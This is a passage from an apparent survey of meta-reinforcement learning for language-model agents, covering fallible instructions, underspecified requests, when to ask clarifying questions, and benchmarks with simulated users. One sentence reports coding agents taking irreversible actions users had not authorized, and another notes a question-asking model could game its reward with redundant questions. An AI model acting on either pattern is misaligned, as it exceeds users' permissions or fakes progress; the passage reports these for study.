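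Now suppose the instruction names the good arm only 95% of the time. It then gives the agent odds of 19:1 in favour of the named arm and reduces its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. If the named arm misses once, the odds fall to 19:9, a belief of 0.68, and the agent should pull it again. After a second miss, the odds are 19:81, a belief of 0.19, and the agent should switch.

A fallible instruction therefore works as a prior. It sets the agent's initial beliefs and how much contrary evidence the agent needs before it departs from the instruction. An agent that uses the instruction this way averages 4.39 payouts over five pulls. One that obeys regardless of the results averages 4.30, and one that ignores the instruction and learns only from payouts averages 3.90.

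### Instructions and descriptions

In ordinary speech, "pull A" and "A is the good arm" convey much the same thing. They differ when the agent later faces a choice the speaker did not anticipate. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studied this difference with a guide who advises a tourist on picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds of mushroom, their features determine their value, and each patch contains three kinds. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue.

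An instruction is a partial policy. If the guide recommends the spotted red mushroom and the next patch has none, a tourist who takes the advice literally can only choose at random. A description gives part of the reward function, so it remains useful in any patch where the feature appears. The better choice depends on how many patches, H, the tourist will visit after hearing the advice. A helpful guide maximizes

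(1/H) × (reward in the visible patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in an unknown patch).

In simulations, instructions were better when H was 1, and descriptions were better when the tourist had to make more choices alone. People followed much the same pattern. As a group, the 99 participants favoured instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips, and 96 of them used both forms. They chose their advice from menus, so it was far more structured than ordinary language.

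A listener can also learn about the reward function from an instruction by working out which values would have led a helpful guide to give it. Sumers and colleagues gave a learning agent inferences from participants' advice as its starting point, and the agent then improved by trial and error. Without advice, the agent scored 12.14 points less over 25 choices than it would have by always picking the best mushroom. Advice reduced that gap to between 9.42 and 10.23 points, depending on how the agent interpreted it.

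A request to a coding agent can be an instruction, such as "Add a cache to the search function", or a description of the desired result, such as "search has to return results within a second". If the function already has a cache, an agent with only the instruction has to guess what the user wanted, while an agent with the description can measure the delay and look for another cause. The description conveys more about the reward function, but it leaves the agent to work out what to do.

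### Interpreting words and inferring a task

RL researchers worked with written tasks well before language models became agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) calls a problem language-conditional if language is part of the task itself, as with the command "Go to the red hat". In language-assisted RL, text makes learning easier but isn't essential. For example, a game manual might explain that a key opens doors of its own colour. In the terms of the previous section, the command describes the reward function and the manual describes the dynamics, while a user's request can describe both.

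Standard definitions of language-conditional RL assume that instructions are unambiguous. In *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward is a function of the state, the action and the instruction, and each instruction specifies exactly one task. An agent that understands the instruction therefore has no task left to infer, but it may still fail to understand it, as a small experiment by Xie and colleagues demonstrates.

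One experiment placed ten possible goals on a grid and used numbers as instructions. A random code, which the agent could not see, assigned each number to a goal. The agent had to learn the code from 1,024 recorded trajectories, without any practice of its own. With fewer than 16 numbers, it usually reached the right goal. As the count rose to 512, each number appeared in only about two trajectories, and the agent's success rate dropped sharply. Doubling the size of the network did not solve the problem.

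Xie and colleagues call this task ambiguity, but every number had a single meaning, and the agent had not learned p(x | z), the connection between words and tasks. By contrast, even a listener with perfect English cannot tell from "Make me a hot drink" whether the customer wants tea. More training data can teach an agent a code and that most customers want coffee, but the agent needs evidence from the current trial to find out what this customer wants.

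A language model learns most of the connection between words and tasks before RL begins, by predicting text. Training on fully specified tasks can further improve how it interprets instructions, but gives it little reason to practise finding out what an instruction leaves out. This may be part of why, as Jiang and colleagues describe, agents trained with ordinary RL often learn a fixed policy and struggle to explore and adapt during a test. Changing how much of the task the prompt reveals during training can vary how much the agent has to find out.

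### Three questions about a hidden variable

Many things are unknown to an agent at the start of an episode, and only some of them make its situation resemble meta-RL. Three questions help to identify them:

1. Is the variable fixed within a trial and different between trials?
2. Does the best behaviour depend on it?
3. From what can the agent learn it: words, observation, a user's answer, or reward?

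The agent does not need to infer a variable that has the same value in every trial, because ordinary training can build it into the weights. For instance, if every grading machine blocks network access, the agent can gradually learn to write code that works offline. A variable that changes within a trial, such as the outcome of each pull, is also not part of the task variable, though the agent may still need to track something that changes, such as the position of an object behind a wall. Beck and colleagues describe a version of meta-RL for tasks with such hidden states, where only part of what the agent cannot see stays constant throughout a trial.

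The length of a trial also affects how much a discovery about the task can help the agent. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) gives a language model several episodes of one task and keeps the full transcript in its context, so a discovery in one episode can help in the next. In a trial of one episode, the agent has to make the discovery early enough to use it in that episode.

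The table applies the three questions to some of the examples so far.

| Unknown variable | Fixed within a trial, different between trials | Affects the best behaviour | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good arm in the bandit | Yes | Yes | Reward, or words if someone names the arm |
| Result of the next pull | No | No, because the agent must choose first | Reward, once the pull is over |
| Destinations of the coloured buses | Yes | Yes | Observation |
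| Destinations of the grey buses | Yes | No | Observation |
| Tea or coffee for "a hot drink" | Yes | Yes | The customer's answer |
| Network block on every grading machine | No | Yes | Reward across many training tasks |

An agent can get evidence about one variable from several sources. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request to "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether the user will accept a layover. The agent could ask about these, though asking would use up some of the user's patience. In their flight experiment, the agent also saw which flights the user had chosen in five earlier rounds, so it could infer some preferences from those choices.

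Language can even replace numerical reward from the environment. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), a teacher knows the reward function and the learner does not. The learner acts, the teacher comments in ordinary language, and the learner updates its belief about how much the teacher values each feature.

Unlike classic meta-RL agents, language-model agents often have to act without observing any reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, for example, cannot observe the true reward for completing the user's task, so it uses a language model to estimate how well a proposed action would serve each possible intent. The estimate helps the assistant choose an action, but it comes from the assistant itself and provides no new evidence about what the user wants.

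If the payouts in the five-pull bandit are hidden, the agent receives its total only after the last pull and has no other way to check the arms.

| Instruction | Expected payouts if the agent sees each result | Expected payouts if it sees none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.90 | 2.50 |
| Names the good arm 95% of the time | 4.39 | 4.30 |
| Always names the good arm | 4.50 | 4.50 |

A perfect instruction is worth 2.0 payouts when the agent can't see its payouts, compared with 0.60 when it can. Without visible payouts, the agent has no other way to find the good arm. If the instruction names the wrong arm, that agent keeps pulling it and collects 0.5 payouts, while an agent that sees each result switches in time to collect about 2.5 on average.

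## Underspecified instructions

An agent that sees no reward while it works can still ask the user what they meant. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the instruction leaves unspecified and how much asking would disrupt the user.

An instruction is underspecified if it is compatible with several tasks that call for different behaviour. "Book me a flight to London on Tuesday" doesn't name an airline, but if the user would be happy with any of them, the agent doesn't need to ask which one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action, and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition for programming tasks, under which an instruction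 is underspecified only if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution.

### Missing, ambiguous and unformed

An instruction can leave out information or state it ambiguously. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds both kinds of gap into the same tasks. In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, which could mean a line count or several other things. In the missing version, the user identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce. The agent can use the ambiguous wording to rule out some tasks, but when the information is missing, it has little more than its prior to go on.

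A missing rule can be harder to notice than a missing goal. In a scheduling task, the full instructions forbid the agent from opening certain protected material. Without that rule, the request still seems complete, so nothing in it prompts the agent to ask a question.

The user may also not have decided what they want. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, calls this intent underspecification and separates it from encoding ambiguity, in which the speaker has a definite meaning but chooses words that also fit another. With encoding ambiguity, the speaker could use the expression x for either of two meanings, m₁ and m₂, so p(x | m₁) > 0 and p(x | m₂) > 0. With intent underspecification, the speaker's distribution over meanings is still spread out when they start to talk. A customer who asks for "a hot drink"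 but already wants tea can answer a clarifying question in one word. If the customer hasn't chosen yet, the hidden task variable z has no value, so the question can't reveal it.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) notes that existing systems tend to settle on a single interpretation in both situations. In *DiscoverLLM* (2026), goals emerge over a conversation, so a user who has not yet thought of a cat cannot answer "what type of pet?" Users can also change their minds, as in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where a user searching for a restaurant in New York switches to searching in Brooklyn. The calculation below assumes that the user has a definite intention and keeps it.

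### When to ask

Suppose the likeliest reading of an instruction is correct with probability p. Acting on the correct reading is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth 0, and a question costs c. If the agent acts at once, its expected value is p. If it asks and the answer always identifies the task, it succeeds for certain and pays for the question, which gives 1 − c. It should therefore ask when

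1 − p > c.

Users can't always answer, and agents can't always use what they hear. Let q be the probability that the answer is usable. When it isn't, the agent falls back on the likeliest reading and succeeds with probability p. The value of asking is then

q × 1 + (1 − q) × p − c = p + q(1 − p) − c,

and the agent should ask when

q(1 − p) > c.

With p = 0.7, q = 0.6 and c = 0.1, asking a question adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the expected value and subtracts 0.1, raising it from 0.70 to 0.78. With p = 0.95, the question adds only 0.03, so asking would lower the expected value from 0.95 to 0.88. The agent should not ask in that case even if the user always gives a perfect answer, because the answer could add at most 0.05, which is less than c.

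If a wrong action also does damage L, for instance by deleting a database, the condition becomes q(1 − p)(1 + L) > c. With L = 9, the agent should ask even at p = 0.95, because the question now adds 0.30. This case is realistic for agents that run commands on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists incidents in which coding agents from several vendors took irreversible actions that users had not authorized.

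We can also write the rule as a confidence threshold, p < 1 − c / (q(1 + L)). The agent should ask whenever p is below 0.83 in the first example, and below 0.98 when the damage is included. A developer who tunes a single threshold on harmless tasks will therefore get too few questions on dangerous ones. Dong and colleagues use the general form of this rule, subtracting the cost of a question from its value of information. Without any tuning, their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost.

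The rule treats an unusable answer as harmless. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, 9% of the users' answers contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the other runs that included a question. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, but a wrong answer can leave an agent worse off than acting on its own best guess.

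### Noticing a gap and using the answer

An agent can apply the rule only if it notices that p is low. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 500 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from which human reviewers had removed the badly specified ones. A language model summarized each issue, dropping details such as error messages and code snippets. The coding agent received the original issue in the Full setting and only the summary in the Hidden setting. In the Interaction setting, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, another language model that had the original issue and the locations of the files to change. The simulated user answered only from this material and otherwise said it didn't have the information.

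In the detection experiment, the agent received either an original issue or a summary and could ask questions. The ideal agent would ask about every summary and none of the originals. An agent that never asks scores 50%. The prompt said questions were allowed (neutral), told the agent to check that it had everything it needed (moderate), or said questions were critical to success (strong).

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
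|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt, although it was about as good at solving the original issues as Claude Sonnet 4. Under the strong prompt, Llama asked questions about 93% of the issues that were already fully specified. Stronger encouragement changed how often most models asked, but it didn't make them much better at telling fully specified issues from underspecified ones. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that discovered a gap later.

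Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues then required the agents to ask questions, to measure whether the answers help. All six models solved significantly more issues than in the Hidden setting, with relative gains of up to 74%, but significantly fewer than in the Full setting. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance and Llama reached 54%. Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0 questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but they obtained similar amounts of information, as measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the text. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only for information they couldn't find there.

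Qwen 3 Coder also illustrates that q depends on the agent as well as the user. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched the repository for them anyway. It solved 52% of the issues where it had received file locations and 55% of the others. In the Hidden setting, it sometimes supplied a missing detail from memory. SWE-Bench issues are public, so a model may have seen them in training. If so, p was unusually high in this experiment, and asking would help more on private code.

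These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also rarely ask questions. On the information-gathering tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, where most of the omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Only 24% of all the models' questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. In comparisons of runs of the same task, those with a question did better than those without one for four models and worse for five.

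*CONTRA* (2026) addresses underspecified instructions by having a coding agent search widely for possible clarifying questions and then keep those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. With a limit of five questions, it identified the necessary ones more accurately than three other methods, including ones that let the model decide whether to ask, on all four agents tested.

### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

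AM-Bench varies which part of an instruction is unclear. It contains 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. Each task has a full version and six others, each with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Huang and colleagues combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, and ran every combination three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in all. They scored task completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and success requires both. They judged every run against the full version of the task, including any rule that the agent never saw.

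Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
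| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents rarely finished when the goal was unclear, but when a constraint was unclear they finished about as often as usual and broke it. When the constraint was left out entirely, none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. This standard is harsh because it penalizes agents for breaking constraints they were never told about, but it matches the situation of a user who takes a constraint for granted and later finds that the agent ignored it.

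Answering agents' questions would have helped far more with missing goals than with missing constraints, because agents seldom ask about a rule they haven't noticed is missing. No run with a missing constraint succeeded, so the entire estimated gain of 3.2 points comes from runs in which the agent asked a question. If those runs would have succeeded at the average rate for full instructions, agents asked in only about 4% of runs with a missing constraint. The same calculation gives roughly a third for missing goals.

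This also explains why, in the table, a missing goal is worse than an ambiguous one when agents get no replies, but better in the estimate with replies. An agent with no goal has to stop and ask, whereas one with an ambiguous goal can pick an interpretation and carry on. The estimates are probably optimistic, because they assume that a single question recovers everything the instruction left out. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses, so how often a model asks depends partly on the software around it.

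### Asking, assuming or failing to notice

An unstated requirement may not cause any visible failure in a research report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long answer with citations. They collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and then reworded because the answer was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information. The original question had left out its scope in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

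Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and used a language model to sort the responses into three categories. In an "ask" response, the agent requests clarification. In an "assume" response, it acknowledges the gap, states an assumption and answers. In an "unaware" response, it answers without any sign that it noticed the gap. The language model's labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the results for ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks, with all three kinds of information removed. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the answer meets the needs expressed in the complete question.

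| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware | Score, complete question | Score, underspecified question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The citations did not get significantly worse. The agents still summarized their evidence accurately but often answered a different question. One complete question was about using a nebulized drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When a question about a treatment for moderate-to-severe eczema no longer mentioned severity, the agent's most likely interpretation was still correct, so it discussed severe cases and kept its perfect score.

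Agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents unaware of the gap in three of the four conditions. This comparison is between different questions, so it can't separate the effect of stating an assumption from the difficulty of the gap. Agents probably acknowledge a gap when it is large and easy to see, and miss one when the obvious reading is close to what the user wanted.

### Rewarding good questions

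Three recent methods use RL to improve how agents ask questions, and each rewards something different. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads an incomplete software issue and asks one round of questions. A separate coding agent then receives the answers and tries to solve the issue. They reward CLARITI for four properties of its questions rather than for solved issues. Rewarding solved issues would have required running the coding agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions, and it would not have shown which question helped.

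The first stage of the reward checks that the issue doesn't already answer the questions, and the second penalizes generic or repeated questions. The third measures the share of questions that the user could answer, assuming the user knows only what is in the complete issue. The fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information that best predicted success in an earlier analysis of 700 issues, above all error messages. The final reward is the average of the four scores, or zero if the questions fail any stage. Redundant questions have to be removed before answerable ones are rewarded, because otherwise the system could earn reward by asking for information already in the issue. For example, if an issue says that a build failed with exit code 1, the user can certainly answer "What was the exit code?"

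On 250 test issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the complete issue. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 asked questions and 36.8% when CLARITI did, a difference of three issues. CLARITI therefore matched GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per issue instead of 5.1. With an earlier version of CLARITI, trained only to imitate example questions, the agent solved 24.2%, so most of the gain came from RL.

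When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, and they conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent. Their other figures make this less clear. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and the version trained on examples had a higher share, 38.2%, but almost no benefit. Even the full version of CLARITI mostly asked questions that the complete issue could not answer. If a single question had q = 0.37 and carried a penalty of 0.1, it would be worth asking only when p was below about 0.73.

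Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward the outcome of the task itself. At some point in a conversation, the training system makes copies of the situation, with the same history and the same hidden user goal. In some copies, the agent asks a particular question before continuing. In the others, it proceeds as it normally would, which may include asking a question of its own. The average difference in the final result is the residual query value:

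g(h, question) = Q(h, question) − V(h),

where h is the history, Q is the expected result after asking and V is the expected result of proceeding. In the simple model above, g equals q(1 − p) − c, but the paired runs measure it without anyone having to estimate p or q.

CLEAT trains a small controller on these differences to predict which questions are worth asking, and trains the agent on the same outcomes. A question's value rises as the agent learns to use answers and falls as it gets better at managing without them, so CLEAT keeps collecting new comparisons during training. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

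Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested CLEAT in ten settings with a 4-billion-parameter model, and it had the highest average score in all of them. In a travel-planning task, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative, which learned from demonstrations, and 26.7% for the untrained model. On IN3, which tests whether an agent recognizes an incomplete request, it scored 84.0% against 77.5%. Some of its other leads are smaller than the variation between training runs, such as in a puzzle game where CLEAT scored 29.8% and ordinary GRPO scored 29.0%.

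They also tried choosing which questions to practise by how much the answers revealed about the user. This did worse than choosing by predicted value in all six settings where they compared the two, and worse than no guidance in two of them. This fits Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' finding that many questions chosen to reduce entropy did not improve the score.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate facts, removed between 1 and 15 facts from each, and had a language model write a natural request from the rest. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the complete description, then writes its own description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of the hidden facts that it recovers, with no penalty for asking questions. During training, the assistant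 can ask as many questions as there are hidden facts, but an impatient version of the simulated user may stop answering before then.

With a patient user and that number of questions, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden facts and the trained one 78.2%. When they could not ask anything, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so training had not just taught the assistant what photographs usually contain. An assistant trained with impatient users did no better with them, recovering 65.9% of the facts, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users. Both trained assistants also tended to stop too early when they could choose how many questions to ask, perhaps because they had never made that choice in training.

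The improvement also held with human users. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to get the assistant to reproduce a photograph. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the target. The questions and answers were longer, so each exchange took more effort. Participants could look at the target throughout, so they always had a definite goal to describe.

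### Asking as exploration

In meta-RL terms, the user is part of the environment, and the user's answer to a question is an observation that updates the agent's belief in the same way as an instruction. A clear answer can determine z before the agent has tried anything. For example, a robot that asks where the pot is can avoid going to the wrong cupboard first.

In the five-pull bandit, knowing the good arm is worth 0.60 payouts to an agent that sees the result of each pull and 2.0 to one that sees none. If a user can name the good arm with probability q = 0.6 and otherwise says nothing useful, asking the user is worth up to 0.36 payouts to the first agent and up to 1.2 to the second. A language-model agent that gets no reward until the end is like the second agent, so it has more reason to ask than a classic meta-RL agent does.

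RL will reinforce asking only if someone answers. When nobody does, q is zero and a question lowers the expected result by c. An agent that stops to wait for a reply does even worse, because it never finishes the task. Suppose that 70% of the vague requests in a training set mean A and the rest mean B. If no user is available, the best policy is to do A every time. The hidden variable still affects the reward, but the agent has no way to learn its value. If the same agent later works for someone who can answer, with q = 0.6 and c = 0.1, and it keeps guessing, its expected result is 0.08 lower per task than if it asked.

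This may be why many coding and research agents ask so few questions. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues suspect that Qwen 3 Coder's lack of questions comes from its training, and Wen and colleagues found that research agents given vague questions drew more of their search terms from what they had learned in training. Neither team controlled how the agents were trained, so the explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested directly by training the same model on the same incomplete requests with and without a user who replies.

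Training an agent with a user who answers its questions does not always help much. In the CLEAT experiments, ordinary GRPO raised the travel score from 26.7% to 42.3%, but raised the IN3 score only from 65.7% to 66.1%. Similarly, some meta-RL agents never learned to explore the bus routes because they could not yet use what they would have found. CLEAT directly compares asking with proceeding, which gives the agent a clearer signal about the value of the question itself.

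### Acting on a stated assumption

An agent can also choose the likeliest reading, tell the user what it has assumed and carry on. This costs the user almost nothing when the assumption is right, whereas a question interrupts them every time. Let d be the probability that the user notices a wrong assumption and corrects it, and let r be the cost of doing the work again. The expected value is then

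p + (1 − p) × d × (1 − r).

With p = 0.7, d = 0.5 and r = 0.3, this comes to about 0.81, slightly better than the 0.78 from asking first. With p = 0.95, stating the assumption gives 0.97, while asking gives 0.88. With p = 0.3, asking is better, at 0.62 compared with 0.55. With these numbers, the agent should ask when p is below 0.6 and otherwise state its assumption and proceed.

The argument fails if the user cannot undo the action. Telling a user that you assumed they wanted the old database deleted doesn't help once it is gone. The argument also fails in most training environments, where the grader scores the first result and nobody reads the stated assumption. In those environments d is zero, and training gives the agent no reason to disclose its guess.

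Wen and colleagues' scores have the same limitation, because their agents submitted one answer and received no correction. In one of their examples, the complete question named a species of fungus that traps worms in tiny nets, and the incomplete version said only "a fungus". DR Tulu stated that it would interpret the nets in two ways, covered both, and scored 0.25 instead of 0.75. The person who asked could have fixed this by naming the species, which would have taken little effort before the search began and more after they had read the whole report.

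## Simulated users with a hidden intent

RL rewards an agent for asking questions only if someone answers them. People are too slow and expensive for the thousands of conversations that training needs, so developers often use simulated users, whose goals the agent has to find out by talking to them.

### How the setup works

The environment picks a profile that describes who the user is, what they want and how they talk. It puts the profile in the simulator's prompt but not in the agent's. The simulator opens with a request that reveals only part of the profile, and then the simulator and the agent take turns writing messages. The agent may also have tools, for example to search for flights or change a booking. At the end, a grader compares the result with the outcome that the profile calls for.

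*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind for customer service. One profile describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. Davis is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent doesn't see the profile, but it has the shop's written rules and tools for reading and changing orders.

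The part of the profile that determines the correct outcome is a hidden task variable, fixed for one conversation and different in the next. Davis's sadness is in the profile but isn't part of the task variable, because it affects how the replies sound but not which item the shop should take back.

Each conversation is a trial with one episode. The agent can update its belief about z with Bayes' rule as before, but from the user's replies instead of rewards.

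In training, the simulator is a language model that generates replies from the profile and the conversation so far, so it determines the probability of each reply. An agent that learns to interpret these replies is therefore learning how this particular simulator expresses the simulated user's goals.

### A traveller with two unstated preferences

Suppose a traveller wants to fly to Lisbon on Tuesday and there are four flights.

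| Flight | Departure | Journey | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 06:30 | 2 hours | £250 |
| B | 07:00 | 4 hours | £100 |
| C | 11:00 | 3 hours | £400 |
| D | 13:00 | 5 hours | £180 |

The profile sets a budget of £200, £300 or £500 and specifies whether the traveller dislikes early flights, which gives six equally likely profiles. The grader accepts only the shortest journey that fits both preferences. A traveller who doesn't mind early flights should get B with a budget of £200 and A with £300 or £500. One who dislikes early flights should get D with £200 or £300 and C with £500.

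The traveller asks for the quickest flight and mentions neither preference. The agent offers flight A, and the traveller objects that it leaves too early. This rules out the three profiles without a dislike of early flights. It is also weak evidence against a £200 budget, because a traveller with that budget could have objected to the price instead. If that traveller is equally likely to give either objection, the £200 budget has a weight of 1/2 and the other two budgets each have a weight of 1, which gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

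The agent then asks whether £400 would be acceptable, and the traveller declines.

| Evidence so far | Profiles still possible | Best booking | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | All six | A or D | 0.33 |
| Objection to the hour | Dislikes early flights, with £200, £300 or £500 | D | 0.60 |
| Refusal to pay £400 | Dislikes early flights, with £200 or £300 | D | 1.00 |

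The agent still doesn't know the budget, but D is the right choice for both remaining profiles. Another question would have no value, so the agent should book D.

### The τ-bench family

In τ-bench, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it leaves the shop's database in exactly the right final state and gives the user any information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. In the Mei Davis task, the only correct change to the database is to return the water bottle, and the agent's messages have to include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent can get a reward of 1 even if it processes a return without the user's confirmation, which the shop's rules require.

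This grading works only if each profile leads to a single outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguities. For example, if a profile didn't specify a payment method, the simulator might choose a different one on each run. The hidden variable in τ-bench therefore always has a definite value, whereas a real customer may not have decided what they want.

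Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. The profile is the same in every attempt and only the wording of the conversation varies, so a steep fall in pass^k as k grows means that the agent's success depends on how the conversation goes. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

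*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) added a telephone support setting in which the simulated user also has tools. The user can check the status bar of a mock phone or switch off its airplane mode, and the agent has to ask for these actions because it can't perform them. In a second condition, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool itself. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a user than without one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The two conditions nearly compare a hidden task with a stated one on the same problems, but the agent also had to guide the user through each step, so the hidden information accounts for only part of the difference.

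Scores have risen since then. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released a third version in March 2026. Its *τ³-Bench* announcement reports that text agents with reasoning reach about 85% on tasks from the earlier versions. The new version adds voice calls, where the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra. It also adds banking tasks that require the agent to search 698 internal documents. The best model at launch solved about 25% of these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, narrowly ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

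Working out the user's intent is probably not the main obstacle in the banking test. When Sierra gave agents the exact documents they needed, the best result at launch was still only 40%, and Sierra attributes the remaining failures to errors in reasoning and in carrying out actions. Together with the 85% on the older tasks, this suggests that strong agents can usually find out what a cooperative simulated customer wants.

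### UserRL

τ-bench was designed for testing. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments, which they call gyms, for training as well. They trained small Qwen3 models on five of them and kept three for testing. The table compares a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, and the intention score can exceed 1 because it adds up rewards from several turns.

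| Gym | What the agent has to find out or achieve | Used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | The user's travel preferences | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Turtle | The hidden twist in a story | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Function | A secret rule applied to numbers | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Tau | A customer's request, from τ-bench | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Persuade | A change in the user's opinion | Yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
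| Intention | Details missing from a vague request | No | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Telepathy | The thing the user is thinking of | No | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Search | The answer to a general question | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement is in gyms the model had practised in. The gain in Telepathy suggests that some of the skill carries over to a new guessing game, but that test has only 41 items, so the gain is five more correct guesses. The improvements can't all come from RL, because the model first learned to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user.

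Training an agent to ask good questions is difficult when the questions themselves earn no reward. In Telepathy, only a correct guess scores, but the agent needs the earlier answers to make one. When Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own reward, training collapsed. The best method scored the conversation as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … and gave every turn the same credit, so the questions were also credited for a correct guess. With γ = 0.9, each extra question before a correct guess lowers the score by 10%, which works like a penalty for asking. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.57 when trained with this score and 0.51 with a plain sum of rewards.

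### Assistance games

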